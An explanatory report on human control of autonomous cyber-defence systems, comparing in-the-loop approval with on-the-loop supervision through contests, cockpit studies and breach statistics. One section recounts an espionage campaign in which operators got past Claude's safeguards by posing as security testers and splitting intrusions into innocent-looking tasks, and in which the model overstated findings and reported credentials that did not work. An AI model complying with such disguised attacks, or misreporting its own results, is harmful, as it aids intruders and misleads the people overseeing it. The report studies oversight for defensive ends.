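# Man-in-the-loop and man-on-the-loop control of autonomous cyber systems, and the move from one to the other

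## Autonomous cyber systems and the decisions they take

An autonomous cyber system is software that detects, decides and acts on computers or networks without a person choosing each action. Organisations use it mostly for defence, to block hostile traffic, isolate infected machines and repair faulty programs. Whoever runs it must decide how much control people keep. Under in-the-loop control (older texts say man-in-the-loop), the system takes no consequential action until a person approves it. Under on-the-loop control, or man-on-the-loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and intervenes only in exceptional cases. The main argument for moving from approval to supervision is speed, while the doubts concern trust, skill and authority.

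### One alert from start to finish

Most of the decisions at issue arise in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks, examines alerts and responds to attacks. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, also lists wider work for the centre, such as studying attackers and hunting for intruders. Many centres divide the work by tier. In a common division described in *Security Operations*, a practitioner's online checklist, first-tier analysts sort alerts and discard false alarms, second-tier analysts investigate and contain attacks, and a third tier hunts for intruders and takes malicious software apart.

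Suppose, to take an invented but ordinary case, that a payroll clerk opens a booby-trapped attachment on a Wednesday afternoon.

1. At ten past two the next morning a sensor raises an alert, because the clerk's laptop is sending data to an address that nobody in the firm has contacted before. Whoever tuned the sensor, perhaps months ago, decided how odd traffic must look before an alert goes out.
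2. A first-tier analyst opens the alert and has to decide whether it is a false alarm. New backup software would look much the same.
3. The analyst passes it up. A second-tier colleague compares the laptop's records with the login records and finds that the clerk's account entered the payroll server an hour earlier. The colleague must now decide whether this is an attack and how far it has spread, usually on incomplete evidence.
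4. Next comes the choice of a containment action, meaning a step that limits the attack. The analyst could isolate the laptop, disable the account, block the outside address or take the payroll server off the network. Watching the intruder a little longer, to learn what else they have reached, is also an option.
5. Isolating one laptop costs little at that hour. Taking payroll down the day before payday is another matter, and somebody has to decide whether the analyst may do it alone or must wake a manager.
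6. Once the malicious software is gone, somebody decides when the machines are clean enough to reconnect.

The fifth of these decisions is often made outside the centre, which fits the advice of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, that organisations should build incident response into their operations as a whole.

Software can take over any of these decisions, but the consequences of a mistake vary widely. Wrongly dismissing an alert leaves an intruder in the system, while a wrong containment action causes damage directly. *Cyber Autonomy* (Ko, 2020) gives the extreme example of software that runs a nuclear power plant, which nobody should shut down abruptly, whatever a security tool has found in it.

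### Scripts and choices

Much of what vendors sell as autonomy is a script. Ko describes the typical "playbook" as a preprogrammed workflow of the form "if this is true, then do x; otherwise, do y". A playbook for the payroll case might isolate any computer that contacts a blacklisted address. It would isolate both the clerk's laptop and the payroll server, unless its author had written a separate rule for the server.

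The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, made a usable distinction between automated and autonomous systems. An automated system follows prescriptive rules without deviation, while an autonomous system must be able to devise different courses of action and choose among them to achieve a goal, based on the information it has about the world, itself and the situation. The board conceded that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense.

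In practice, a playbook with two thousand branches can be hard to distinguish from a system that chooses its own actions, but the difference still matters for supervision. A manager can read a script beforehand and learn what it would do to the payroll server. With a system that chooses, the manager has to rely on tests, limits on what the system may access, and the chance to intervene.

Intrusion-blocking systems, which inspect traffic and drop whatever looks hostile, are mostly at the scripted end. The board's example was Tutelage, which guarded the Pentagon's unclassified network. It inspected more than three million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) a second and, by the board's account, had prevented hundreds of millions of attacks over five years. That total does not measure how much legitimate traffic Tutelage also dropped. But nobody could have approved those blocks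 one at a time, so in-the-loop control of this kind of action had already ended before the debate about it began. Automated response applies the same approach to machines and accounts, running playbooks that isolate a computer or disable a login.

Learning agents for network defence choose their own actions. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in a simulated network and receives a reward for good results. The most detailed plan for such an agent is *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), from a NATO research group. The group assumed a military vehicle with an infected computer, jammed communications and no cyber expert on board. The agent works in a repeating cycle. It gathers data from the vehicle's systems and assesses their state, then plans possible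 responses, selects one, carries it out, monitors the effects and adjusts. It may delete or quarantine software, but only on the computer where it resides and only within rules of engagement. The group admitted that an action might "break" the friendly computer or destroy important data, and argued that a commander has to weigh this risk against the death or destruction an unopposed enemy could cause. A remote controller can direct the agent whenever a link exists, but the group assumed that there would often be no link.

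Recent work often discusses two further kinds of system. A language-model agent is a large language model, the sort of AI behind chatbots, that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps. Flaw-patching tools search a program for mistakes an attacker could exploit, then rewrite the faulty part. These tools may or may not contain a language model, and those that competed in 2016 did not.

### The contest and the phrase

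DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven computer systems attacked one another's software for a little over nine hours while their makers watched. The systems were air-gapped, meaning they had no connection to outside networks, so people could not help them. According to Communications of the ACM, the tournament had a budget of $55 million and began with more than 100 teams, and the finalists prepared for two years.

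David Brumley, whose company ForAllSecure built the winning system, Mayhem, describes the contest in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). DARPA sent every system the same unfamiliar programs. Each system had to find the flaws in them, write exploits (inputs that turn a flaw into a break-in) to use against its rivals, and patch its own copies. DARPA then checked whether each patch was secure and whether it removed functions or slowed the program. It also gave the patches to the competitors, who could look for a way round them or copy the technique. The contest ran for 96 rounds, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

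Mayhem found about two thirds of its bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of odd input until it crashes. It found the rest by symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead down which path through the code. Mayhem then tested several candidate patches against the original program and measured their effect on performance. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5%, the system might leave the known flaw open unless there were signs that somebody was attacking it. As in the payroll problem, the choice was between leaving a flaw open and accepting the drawbacks of fixing it, and Mayhem made that choice without human approval.

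The stakes were points and prize money, including $2 million for the winner (DARPA, 2016), and no customers depended on the programs. TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* reports that the winner, Mayhem, crashed, did nothing for most of the later part of the contest, and then recovered for no apparent reason. Its earlier lead was still enough to win. On a working network, an operator would want to step in during a stall of that length, but the contest rules did not allow for an operator. In this report's terms, the final tested out-of-the-loop control, in which no person can affect the action while it is under way.

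Mayhem then played the human teams at DEF CON, the hacking conference next door. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, had predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last of fifteen, with 72,047 points against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, although Brumley notes that it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. The systems of 2016 handled only the program formats and classes of flaw that the organisers had specified. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) judge that these systems' methods did not carry over to varied software or unpredictable networks.

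The policy argument had started before the contest. The Defense Science Board finished gathering evidence for its study of autonomy in August 2015 and published it in June 2016. The study distinguished autonomy "in motion", as in robots and vehicles, from autonomy "at rest", which operates only in software and includes most cyber systems. For missile, space and cyber defence, where decisions must be fast and monitoring must be continuous, the board thought there might be no alternative to autonomy.

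One of the study's ten proposed projects was an automated cyber-response system under US Cyber Command, at $50 million a year for two to three years. Sensors would feed an "option development engine" holding the relevant law and policy in machine-readable form. The engine would rank the ways of stopping an attack, and the system would carry out a response that broke no rule. If every option broke at least one rule, the system would flag the conflict and look for a workaround or request a waiver. The plan therefore already provided for people to step in when no option complied with every rule, and elsewhere the study referred to "human-on-the-loop" intervention.

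The term man-on-the-loop reached a wider cyber-policy readership that November in Nextgov's *The Most Militarily Decisive Use of Autonomy You Won't See*, an article by Christopher Meissner and Linton Wells. Both worked with Avascent, a consultancy with defence clients, and Wells had earlier been the Pentagon's chief information officer. They complained that the Defense Department's 2015 cyber strategy did not contain the word "autonomy", and cited the board's study and the Cyber Grand Challenge as signs of progress. In a sentence about how hard it would be to adapt military training, they define man-on-the-loop in passing as a system that calls for human decisions "only in rare and critical cases". The article gives no test for "rare" or "critical", but such a system needs one because it has to recognise a critical case before any person has looked at it.

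### What the systems can do in late 2026

DARPA ran a second tournament, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, using language models and real open-source software instead of purpose-built programs. The rules still banned human help, and Trail of Bits (2025), the firm that came second, describes the entries as fully automated. In the final, the seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The rates at the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a successful task cost about $152.

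Planted flaws are an imperfect guide because someone designed them to be found. But the systems also found 18 real flaws, twelve in Java programs and six in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists only eleven patches for the Java programs, three of them without a working demonstration of the flaw, and none for the C programs. DARPA reported the real flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, so outside the contest a person could still review a patch before it went into use. The machine's 45 minutes of work leave time for that review, but a containment action at ten past two in the morning may not.

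Attackers have moved at least as fast. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected somebody using its model Claude to break into several networks at once. The model directed ordinary, freely available security-testing tools with little human involvement, and succeeded despite errors in its reasoning. Dotterrer and colleagues call this the first documented autonomous cyber attack. A more cautious reading, in an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, is that a state was trying out autonomous components piecemeal.

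Since then the models have improved. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen has an interest in this claim, because it is a defence contractor and concludes from it that the United States must speed up its machine-speed defences. However, the West Point paper similarly reports that the newest models can attack networks of many machines without the special supporting software that earlier ones needed.

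Defensive agents that act on live networks are less advanced. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found that learning agents could observe only networks of limited complexity and take only limited actions on them. Dotterrer and colleagues report that by 2026 such agents are quick at choosing a containment action or changing a firewall rule under time pressure, but still struggle with unfamiliar network layouts. Defensive agents lag partly because they are harder to deploy. One person can launch an attacking agent with hardly any infrastructure, whereas a defender has to connect the agent to existing systems, validate it and get several parts of an organisation to agree on its use.

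## What in-the-loop and on-the-loop control mean

Writers on autonomous systems agree more on the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" than on what they mean. The arrangements differ in who starts the action, what happens if the person does nothing, and who notices that a case is exceptional.

In the payroll case, the simplest containment action is to isolate the clerk's laptop at ten past two in the morning. Under in-the-loop control, the system proposes the isolation, which starts only when an analyst approves it. If the analyst is busy or asleep, the laptop keeps sending data out. The analyst also has to spot anything unusual about the case, such as the odd traffic being a backup announced last week. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, add the condition that the person has time to evaluate each recommendation.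 They think the arrangement suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory.

Under on-the-loop control, the system takes the laptop off the network without waiting for the analyst to act. Hobbs and Li describe a supervisor who receives status updates and gives guidance while the system acts. They recommend on-the-loop control where people cannot decide fast enough or do not need to approve every decision.

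Under out-of-the-loop control, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge final, people can set the goals beforehand and read the logs afterwards, but cannot intervene while the system runs. Hobbs and Li suggest it where regular contact with an operator is impossible. The defensive agent that the NATO group planned for military vehicles would move from on-the-loop to out-of-the-loop control whenever its radio link dropped, with no change to the software. The terms therefore describe a person's control over a particular action at a particular time, and a vendor who calls a whole product "human-in-the-loop" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

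| Arrangement | Who starts the action | If the person does nothing | Who has to notice an exceptional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-loop control | The person, by approving it | The action does not happen | The person, on reading the proposal |
| On-the-loop control, supervision by request | The system, except in cases it refers to a person | Routine actions go ahead; a referred action waits, unless the designers chose another default | The system |
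| On-the-loop control, supervision by veto | The system | The action goes ahead | The person, by watching |
| Out-of-the-loop control | The system | The action goes ahead, and the person could not have stopped it | Nobody who can act in time |

### Request and veto

On-the-loop control has two rows in the table because people use the phrase in two senses. Under the definition in the 2016 Nextgov article, the system calls for human decisions only in rare and critical cases. This is supervision by request. The system determines when to request a decision, and the analyst can do other work until then.

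*Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) describes supervision by veto, in which a person monitors the machine and can override or stop it. Its example is Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself but has an abort button. The paper contrasts this with the Patriot antimissile system, which selects a target by rules people have set but does not fire until an operator confirms.

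Supervision by veto needs somebody awake and watching a display that shows what is about to happen. It fails when that person doesn't notice a problem, even though the warning may have been on the screen the whole time. Supervision by request needs software that can detect when it cannot handle a case. If the software fails to detect such a case, it does not alert anyone, and the staff cannot distinguish a night when it missed something dangerous from a quiet one.

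An aviation accident shows how automation can fail to alert the people supervising it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes an engine failure on a China Airlines Boeing 747 off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to the controls to keep the wings level, but the crew could not easily see how much. When they disengaged it, the force they needed to hold the aircraft level surprised them, and the 747 fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they recovered. Olson, then a US Air Force major, argues that a struggling human colleague usually gets worse gradually, which gives others time to notice, while a machine often fails without warning.

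An organisation can combine the two forms, so that the system refers some cases to a person for approval and acts on the rest unless a person stops it. The organisation still has to decide what happens when the system requests approval and nobody answers, and at night this default may well determine the outcome. The system can wait, go ahead, or take a milder step in the meantime, such as blocking one outside address and leaving the server running.

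In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) define the terms in another way. The person on the loop controls only the planning, while the person in the loop has complete control to start or stop the automation. An operator with an abort button could therefore be in the loop by their definition and on the loop by Nahavandi's. Two officials who agree that a system must keep "a human on the loop" could have incompatible systems in mind.

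### The Defense Science Board's three actions

The Defense Science Board illustrated the difference with a diagram of three actions. Act1 is an ordinary action that needs only confirmation, Act2 is outside the limits that the designers set, and Act3 is outside the operational context. The board gave no examples, so the ones here use the payroll network. Isolating the clerk's laptop is Act1. Taking the payroll server off the network, which the designers had forbidden, is Act2. If the intruder crosses into the network of a company that the firm bought last month, where nobody has set the system up to work, any action the system takes there is Act3.

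In the board's scheme, the person in the loop confirms Act1 and denies Act2 and Act3. The person on the loop leaves Act1 alone, steps in as needed, and may allow Act2 and Act3 to "take advantage of evolving opportunities". The person on the loop can therefore extend what the system is allowed to do, although a supervisor's usual role is to restrain it, which in this scheme falls to the person in the loop.

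The contrast is less firm than the diagram suggests. An analyst can approve the system's request to take payroll offline. Approvers deny Act2 only if their organisation has told them to enforce the designers' limits, so the difference comes from the authority the organisation gives each person. Moving someone from one position to the other would not by itself create that difference. But under any arrangement, the board allows only people to change the parameters of the mission or the rules of engagement.

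The diagram also doesn't show how the supervisor learns that Act2 has become desirable. Either somebody must follow events closely, or the system must detect that it has reached its limit and alert the supervisor. The board favoured the second option in its accompanying text, which called for systems to assess their own health and surroundings and to warn their human or machine teammates when they had left their design limits or were about to. The 747's autopilot gave its crew no such warning. To give one, a system must be able to detect when it is leaving its envelope of competence, the range of conditions in which tests or experience have shown that it works.

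On the next page, in a summary of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the Defense Science Board equated on-the-loop control with weapons whose attack a person can interrupt. In this sense the person supervises by veto, whereas in the diagram the person on the loop only grants permissions. The board used both senses within two pages without remarking on the difference.

### Ten levels, and two terms from the cockpit

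Engineers were grading human control long before anyone applied the idea to networks. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people steer underwater vehicles from a distance, introduced a ten-level scale that is still widely used. In the wording now most often cited, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them down or suggests one, and leaves the rest to the person. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then must inform the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

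In-the-loop control of an autonomous system corresponds to level 5 and supervision by veto to level 6. At level 7 and above, the person is out of the loop for the action itself, although someone who hears of it promptly may be able to undo it.

Supervision by request has no level of its own. A system that isolates laptops without asking and reports afterwards, but seeks approval before it acts on a server, works at level 7 for laptops and level 5 for servers. Each level on the scale describes a single action, and the scale does not include the escalation rule, which determines when the system must refer a case to a person. Two systems with the same levels but different escalation rules could therefore behave very differently in response to the same events.

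A single number for a whole job also hides differences between its stages. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a guide to an open-source toolkit for AI-run security work, uses a six-level scale for cyber systems that covers planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating separately. This suits practice better, because a firm may be happy for software to scan its network all day but still want to approve every exploit it tries.

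Aviation researchers use a simpler pair of terms that correspond to in-the-loop and on-the-loop control. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start actions on its own, but the term again doesn't specify who should notice an exception. In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, they had a lot to do, or the task was not very critical. The automation had surprised about 78% of them at some point.

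### What pilots missed when they had to consent

A preference for consent is a good reason to adopt it only if people catch bad proposals when asked to consent. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict for the pilot to find. Either the instruction contained incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately.

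The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not refuse or stop the action. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and missed it most often when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson explains why it is so hard to notice when automation does more than expected. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check only the readings that would confirm what they expect. For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits already entered for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to observe those limits, but pilots often do not notice that the computer has deleted them.

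These experiments are evidence about cockpits, but the same problem could arise in cyber defense. An analyst might approve disabling the clerk's account to lock out the intruder, then confirm that the account is disabled. That check would not show that the same account also runs the overnight transfer to the bank, which would now fail.

Other results from the same research suggest that a little more care would not have solved the problem. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page that showed one error still missed it, which Olson blames on a cluttered display of similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice faulty automation. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. When the aircraft loaded instructions into its computer automatically,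 pilots were less likely to spot an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. The aircraft then climbed, and some pilots tried to troubleshoot an autopilot that they wrongly assumed was broken.

Olson's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), supervised by Sarter, also reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were both associated with poorer detection. The result for low trust is surprising, since one would expect a wary pilot to look harder. It suggests that suspicion does little to help a pilot who does not know what to look for.

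Olson and Sarter studied consent and did not compare it with exception, so their experiment cannot show that the same pilots would have done better as supervisors. This is doubtful, because Olson also cites simulator studies in which people who had handed a task to automation monitored it too poorly to detect problems. The results do undermine the assumption that an approval step works as a check. Consent worked worst in the experiment under time pressure, which is also when pilots in the survey were more willing to give it up.

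Cowen and Williams nevertheless recommend management by consent rather than by exception for weapons control, unless there is almost no time to decide. They argue that having to approve each step keeps operators engaged and so makes them less likely to accept whatever the automation proposes. They offer no experiment to support this, and Olson and Sarter's pilots missed conflicts even though they had to respond to each instruction. But the display Cowen and Williams propose would also set out the steps behind a recommendation and make the operator criticise them and consider alternatives. That at least addresses the cause Olson and Sarter identified, poor feedback about what the automation is going to do.

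### Awkward cases

Suppose an analyst approves every containment action within two seconds of its appearing. This is formally in-the-loop control, because no action starts without the analyst's approval. In effect, the system is acting alone after a short delay, although the log records a person as responsible. A manager can't tell from the approval rate whether the analyst is checking, because a careful analyst would also approve every action if all of them were sound. To find out, the manager has to insert some bad proposals and see whether the analyst stops them, much as Olson and Sarter did with pilots. Even a conscientious analyst may fail if the system's reasoning is too hard to follow. Olson expects people in that position either to accept the system's actions blindly or to interfere with correct ones.

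A five-second veto window has the opposite problem, because the rules allow a person to intervene but the person may not have time to do so. Level 6 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale covers both a five-second window and a five-hour one. A sailor already watching the Phalanx display might press the abort button in time. An analyst with other alerts open has to notice the message, work out which machine it concerns and remember that the machine runs payroll. For that analyst the action is effectively out of the loop, unless it is easy to reverse. Reconnecting a laptop is usually simple, so an objection that arrives a minute late does little harm. Shutting down a server halfway through a payment run may do damage that switching it back on cannot undo. Whether a window is long enough therefore depends on how long a person needs to understand the case and how hard the action is to reverse.

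If a manager read and approved a response script last March and the script isolates a server tonight, the manager has pre-authorised a class of actions. Nobody has approved tonight's action, and the manager could not have weighed the risk to a server that the firm installed in July. This is on-the-loop control if an analyst is watching and can stop the script, and out-of-the-loop control if nobody is watching, however carefully the manager read the script. Cowen and Williams might well call both versions on-the-loop, since for them control over the plan is enough. The Defense Science Board went further and argued that all acts must follow policy, whether people or machines carry them out, so in some sense no behaviour is completely autonomous. This is a fair reminder that somebody is responsible for the policy, but it is useless for classifying systems because it puts a person in every loop.

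A system that asks a person about one action in ten does not necessarily leave people with a tenth of the control. Suppose it takes 1,000 containment actions a month, of which 20 would seriously damage the business, and refers 100 to an analyst. Those 100 could include all 20 dangerous actions or none of them. If the system picked the 100 at random, the analyst would see about two of the 20. The referred actions are under in-the-loop control. Control over the other 900 depends on whether anyone can see them in advance and stop them, which the one-in-ten figure does not show.

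### An espionage campaign with people at the gates

The best-documented real case, a break-in campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, does not fit neatly into any one row of the table. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

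Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. A shorter account under the same title says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day. The company could see how the group used Claude but not what the operators did elsewhere, so it inferred the human share from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests.

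These percentages measure labour, and someone who does a tenth of the work can still make every important decision. The operators kept several decisions. They approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and decided what data to take and keep. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

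At these gates the AI waited for a person's approval, which is in-the-loop control. Between them it started its own actions and carried on if the operators did nothing. The campaign was in-the-loop by Nahavandi's definition, under which a machine works for a period and then stops and waits for a human command. It was not in-the-loop by the stricter definition of Hobbs and Li, under which the system takes no action without approval. Anthropic contrasted the campaign with an operation from earlier in 2025 in which people remained "very much in the loop". Classifying each action separately, rather than the whole campaign, removes the disagreement.

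Claude had already done much of the work before each approval. In the exploitation example, it had tested its exploit and confirmed from the target's responses that it worked before the operator was asked to approve exploitation. In the database example, it had created a backdoor account, a hidden way back in, before the operator approved the final selection of data to steal. Most defenders would consider creating a backdoor consequential, but no person was in the loop for it. In-the-loop control covers only the actions that somebody has decided are consequential, and these operators chose those actions to suit themselves.

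ATT&CK, defenders' standard catalogue of attack techniques, does not record how much human control an attack involved. In a 2026 review of misuse of its models, Anthropic mapped all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK's categories. It found no entry for AI-directed execution without human intervention, which it regards as one of the behaviours that distinguish the most dangerous attackers. Two intrusions that use the same techniques would therefore get the same ATT&CK description even if a person approved every step of one and none of the other.

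The operators required approval at fixed stages instead of relying on Claude to recognise when a person was needed. That was prudent, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Supervision that depends on the system asking for help offers no protection against this kind of error, because a system that reports a useless password as a working one has not detected a problem to ask about. The approval gates offered little more protection if the operator only read the AI's own summary, since the summary could contain the same false claim.

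People therefore had to check the AI's claims independently, for instance by trying the credentials. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by a firm that tests AI systems for security risks, describes people coming back into the loop to see which credentials worked and which findings were worth pursuing. According to the analysis, this checking slowed the campaign, and Anthropic also considered the false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers could quickly test a stolen password by trying to log in, but a defender has no equally quick way to test a system's report that the clerk's laptop is clean.

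## The argument that human approval is too slow

An attacker's software can act within seconds, while a defender who waits for an analyst's approval may take minutes or hours. Most people who want to move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control start from that difference. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks now move faster than people can decide.
2. While a defender waits for approval, the damage grows.
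3. The system's unaided decisions are good enough.
4. Organisations should therefore drop approval for most actions.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues for the first two premises. AI can cut the time needed to gather and interpret information almost to nothing, but as long as a person has to decide, the whole cycle runs at human speed. If the attacker doesn't wait for a person to decide, the author writes, a review that seemed prudent in 2020 can be the reason the defender loses. The author applies this only to certain decisions, mostly in cyber operations, and wants people to keep making the others.

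### Patching time and exploit time

Ko made an early version of the argument in 2020, about software flaws. Ko divides the defender's work into three periods: X, from the discovery of a flaw to its public announcement; Y, the time it takes to write a patch; and Z, the time it takes to install the patch on working systems. Criminals need time A to exploit a flaw once it is public, or time B if they found it themselves. Ko calls it disastrous for an organisation when A or B is shorter than X + Y + Z, and cites the WannaCry attack, which disabled unpatched equipment in British hospitals.

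The comparison with A is slightly unfair to defenders, because A begins when the flaw becomes public, and X is over by then. A should instead be compared with Y + Z, which is still much longer. Ko cites an average Z of 39 days in 2018, with one flaw taking 340 days.

Attackers have become much faster since then, although the available figures measure from different starting points. The Cipher Brief article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploit. That average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures from the release of a proof of concept, which is published code showing that a flaw can be exploited. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed of flaws with a proof of concept came within 48 hours of the release. Because CrowdStrike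 counted only exploitation that its own staff saw, this figure does not show what share of all flaws attackers exploit within two days.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the time to exploit a flaw from the release of its patch. *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the mean has fallen to minus seven days, so attackers exploit flaws, on average, a week before the patch is released (Kutscher, 2026). This does little to support the case against human approval, because nobody can approve a patch that does not exist yet, and approving it instantly on release would protect only the organisations that attackers had not yet reached.

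Approval is only one part of the time it takes to deploy a patch. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists other things that hold up security work in an ordinary firm, such as finding a time when systems can be offline for patching, or getting a firewall change through when nobody is sure what it might break. If the 39 days include one hour for somebody to read and approve the patch, removing that hour makes almost no difference. The tools in DARPA's 2025 contest wrote a patch in 45 minutes on average, which leaves testing and installation as the main delays.

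Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC gave this advice on 1 December 2026, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. That target leaves time for a ten-minute review but not for approval by a committee that meets every two weeks.

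### How fast intruders spread

The usual measure for containment actions is breakout time, which CrowdStrike defines as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. In its Global Threat Report, CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

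A competent analyst can decide whether to isolate a laptop in much less than 29 minutes, but the 29 minutes begin when the intruder gets in, before the analyst starts work. Suppose that in the payroll case the sensor needs eight minutes to pick up the odd traffic, and the first-tier analyst needs ten to open the alert and rule out the new backup software. That leaves eleven minutes for approval, which is plenty for an analyst who has the authority to act but probably not enough for one who has to wake a manager at ten past two in the morning. No arrangement that includes a person would have been fast enough to stop the 27-second intruder.

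The first premise is therefore true of the fastest attacks, but whether it is true of average ones depends on how the defender organises the work. CrowdStrike's figures also call for some caution, because they come from its own observations, cover criminals but not spies, and are published by a company that sells fast automated defence. CrowdStrike has also been careless with at least one headline number. According to its press release, attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, but according to its executive summary, the number of flaws exploited before disclosure rose by 42%.

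Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand over their access to a second group, which steals data or installs ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, reports that the median time from first access to hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell so far because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. The 22-second figure measures how soon the second group can start, and Mandiant notes that this group then acts on its own timetable. Damage may follow within minutes or after several days.

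Mandiant's other main figure, the median dwell time, points the opposite way. Dwell time is how long an intruder is in the network before anyone notices, and the median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences. When an intruder has been in a network for months, waiting 15 minutes for approval makes little difference. But Mandiant investigates breaches that have already succeeded, so its data probably underrepresent attacks that defenders stopped in the first hour, and the typical attack may be shorter than these medians suggest.

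AI is making attackers faster, although Mandiant did not consider it the direct cause of most breaches in 2025. By late 2026, however, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used freely available frameworks that cost little to run and search a network more quickly and thoroughly than a person would. The attacks were noisy, and therefore easy to detect, and exploited only old kinds of weakness. The NCSC thought that established good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. Deleting a forgotten password in advance, for example, removes the need for a quick decision about containing an attack that would have used it.

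### What a delay costs

The second premise is true of some attacks. An intruder copying a customer database takes more records each minute. In a ransomware attack, though, the loss comes mostly in jumps. An intruder on the clerk's laptop has done little harm yet, but once they control the system that manages everyone's logins, the firm may have to rebuild its network. Mandiant found that ransomware groups now also target backups so that victims cannot recover without paying.

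These jumps may come well after the breakout. SecurityBrief UK, summarising an incident-response report in April 2025, said attackers reached the login system in as little as 11 hours and took three days to finish stealing or encrypting data. A fifteen-minute delay matters a great deal just before one of those jumps and hardly at all otherwise, but the analyst usually can't tell which is the case.

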